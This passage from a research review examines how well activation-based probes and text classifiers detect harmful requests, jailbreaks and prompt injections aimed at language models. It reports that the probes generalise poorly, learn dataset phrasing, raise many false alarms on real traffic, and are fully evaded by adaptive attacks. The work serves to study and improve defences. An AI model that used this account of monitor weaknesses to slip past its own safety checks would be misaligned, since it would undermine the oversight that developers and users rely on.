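Wider training seems to help, though the two studies also used different classifiers. Part of the gain comes from the similarity between HarmBench and AdvBench. When Fomin left both out of the training data, the probe flagged 44.6% of their requests, down from 71.1%. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1 70B, the probes flagged at most 17% of the requests in either set.

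To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful words in requests with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama-3.1 8B probe recognised only about 21% of the results as harmless. When the researchers reworded these harmless requests, it recognised 96 to 98%. The probe had evidently learned a lot about how the data sets phrase harmful requests. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, and an MLP probe misjudged the requests with replaced words about as badly as the linear probes did.

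In Fomin's larger study, AUROC for the linear probe on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.996 on familiar data sets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones, and the fall across four models was between 8 and 16.5 points. On unfamiliar data, the linear probe did better than an MLP, which reached 0.841. Nonlinear features may still matter for whether a jailbreak succeeds, but here the MLP's extra flexibility made the detector generalise less well.

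A linear classifier also identified, from the activations, which data set 89.1% of the prompts came from. Fomin tried to remove this information from the activations, which improved detection of the malicious emails by 21.4 percentage points but worsened detection of attacks hidden in tool results by 34.4 points. The signals for source and for malice seem to overlap, so removing one damages the other.

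The results for jailbreaks were more encouraging. Across two jailbreak data sets, Fomin's probe correctly classified 70.8% of prompts when trained on one set and tested on the other, and 69.8% when trained on neither. Training on other harmful requests and prompt injections was apparently almost as useful as training on a different set of jailbreaks. Some signal therefore carries over to unseen jailbreaks, although the probe still misclassified about three in ten prompts.

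Classifiers that use only the text of a prompt, not the model's activations, also do worse on unseen types of jailbreak. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested one such classifier, the small language model BERT, on types missing from its training data. Performance fell furthest on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. Poor transfer is thus a common result of training on one kind of text and testing on another, which is a further reason not to read it as a sign that different jailbreaks work through separate mechanisms inside the attacked model.

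Activations may still carry information that is hard to get from the text alone. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes detectors for models that accept images as well as text. The researchers trained the detectors on two families of attack and tested them on a third. Detectors that read the attacked model's own activations did better than classifiers trained on the outputs of a separate, general-purpose model. The separate model produced only 768 numbers per prompt, so its smaller size could explain some of the difference.

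Detectors seem to handle new harmful goals better than new attack methods. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that an activation-based detector performed well on harmful goals it had not seen, such as a new category of crime, but the requests in that test were disguised in a familiar way. A detector can learn to recognise one kind of cover story regardless of the goal it hides and still miss another kind, so success on new goals does not show that it would detect new attacks.

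### False alarms and attackers who adapt

A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail on one kind of attack. Suppose that every prompt from some attack scores higher than 97% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 3%. The AUROC is 0.97, but a detector allowed to flag only 1% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attack prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found real cases of high AUROC with low detection when they tested four detectors on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. The detectors use a model's internal signals, such as activations or gradients. One was a linear probe trained only on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so all twelve families were new to it.

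They also found that detectors raise far more false alarms on real conversations than on curated test data. One detector compares a prompt's activations with a bank of harmful and harmless examples. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the prompts in a curated set, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the model. A detection rate measured at that threshold therefore overstates what the detector could achieve at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

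Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector can make it worse at catching other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed which examples a detector used for comparison and reset its threshold, coverage of one attack family sometimes improved while coverage of others got worse. A developer who patches a detector after each new jailbreak would need to test it again on the old ones.

All of these tests use attacks that are new to the detector but were not written to defeat it. Real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it gets through. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. It blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapts to its target, and the highest-scoring of those prompts was well below the probe's threshold.
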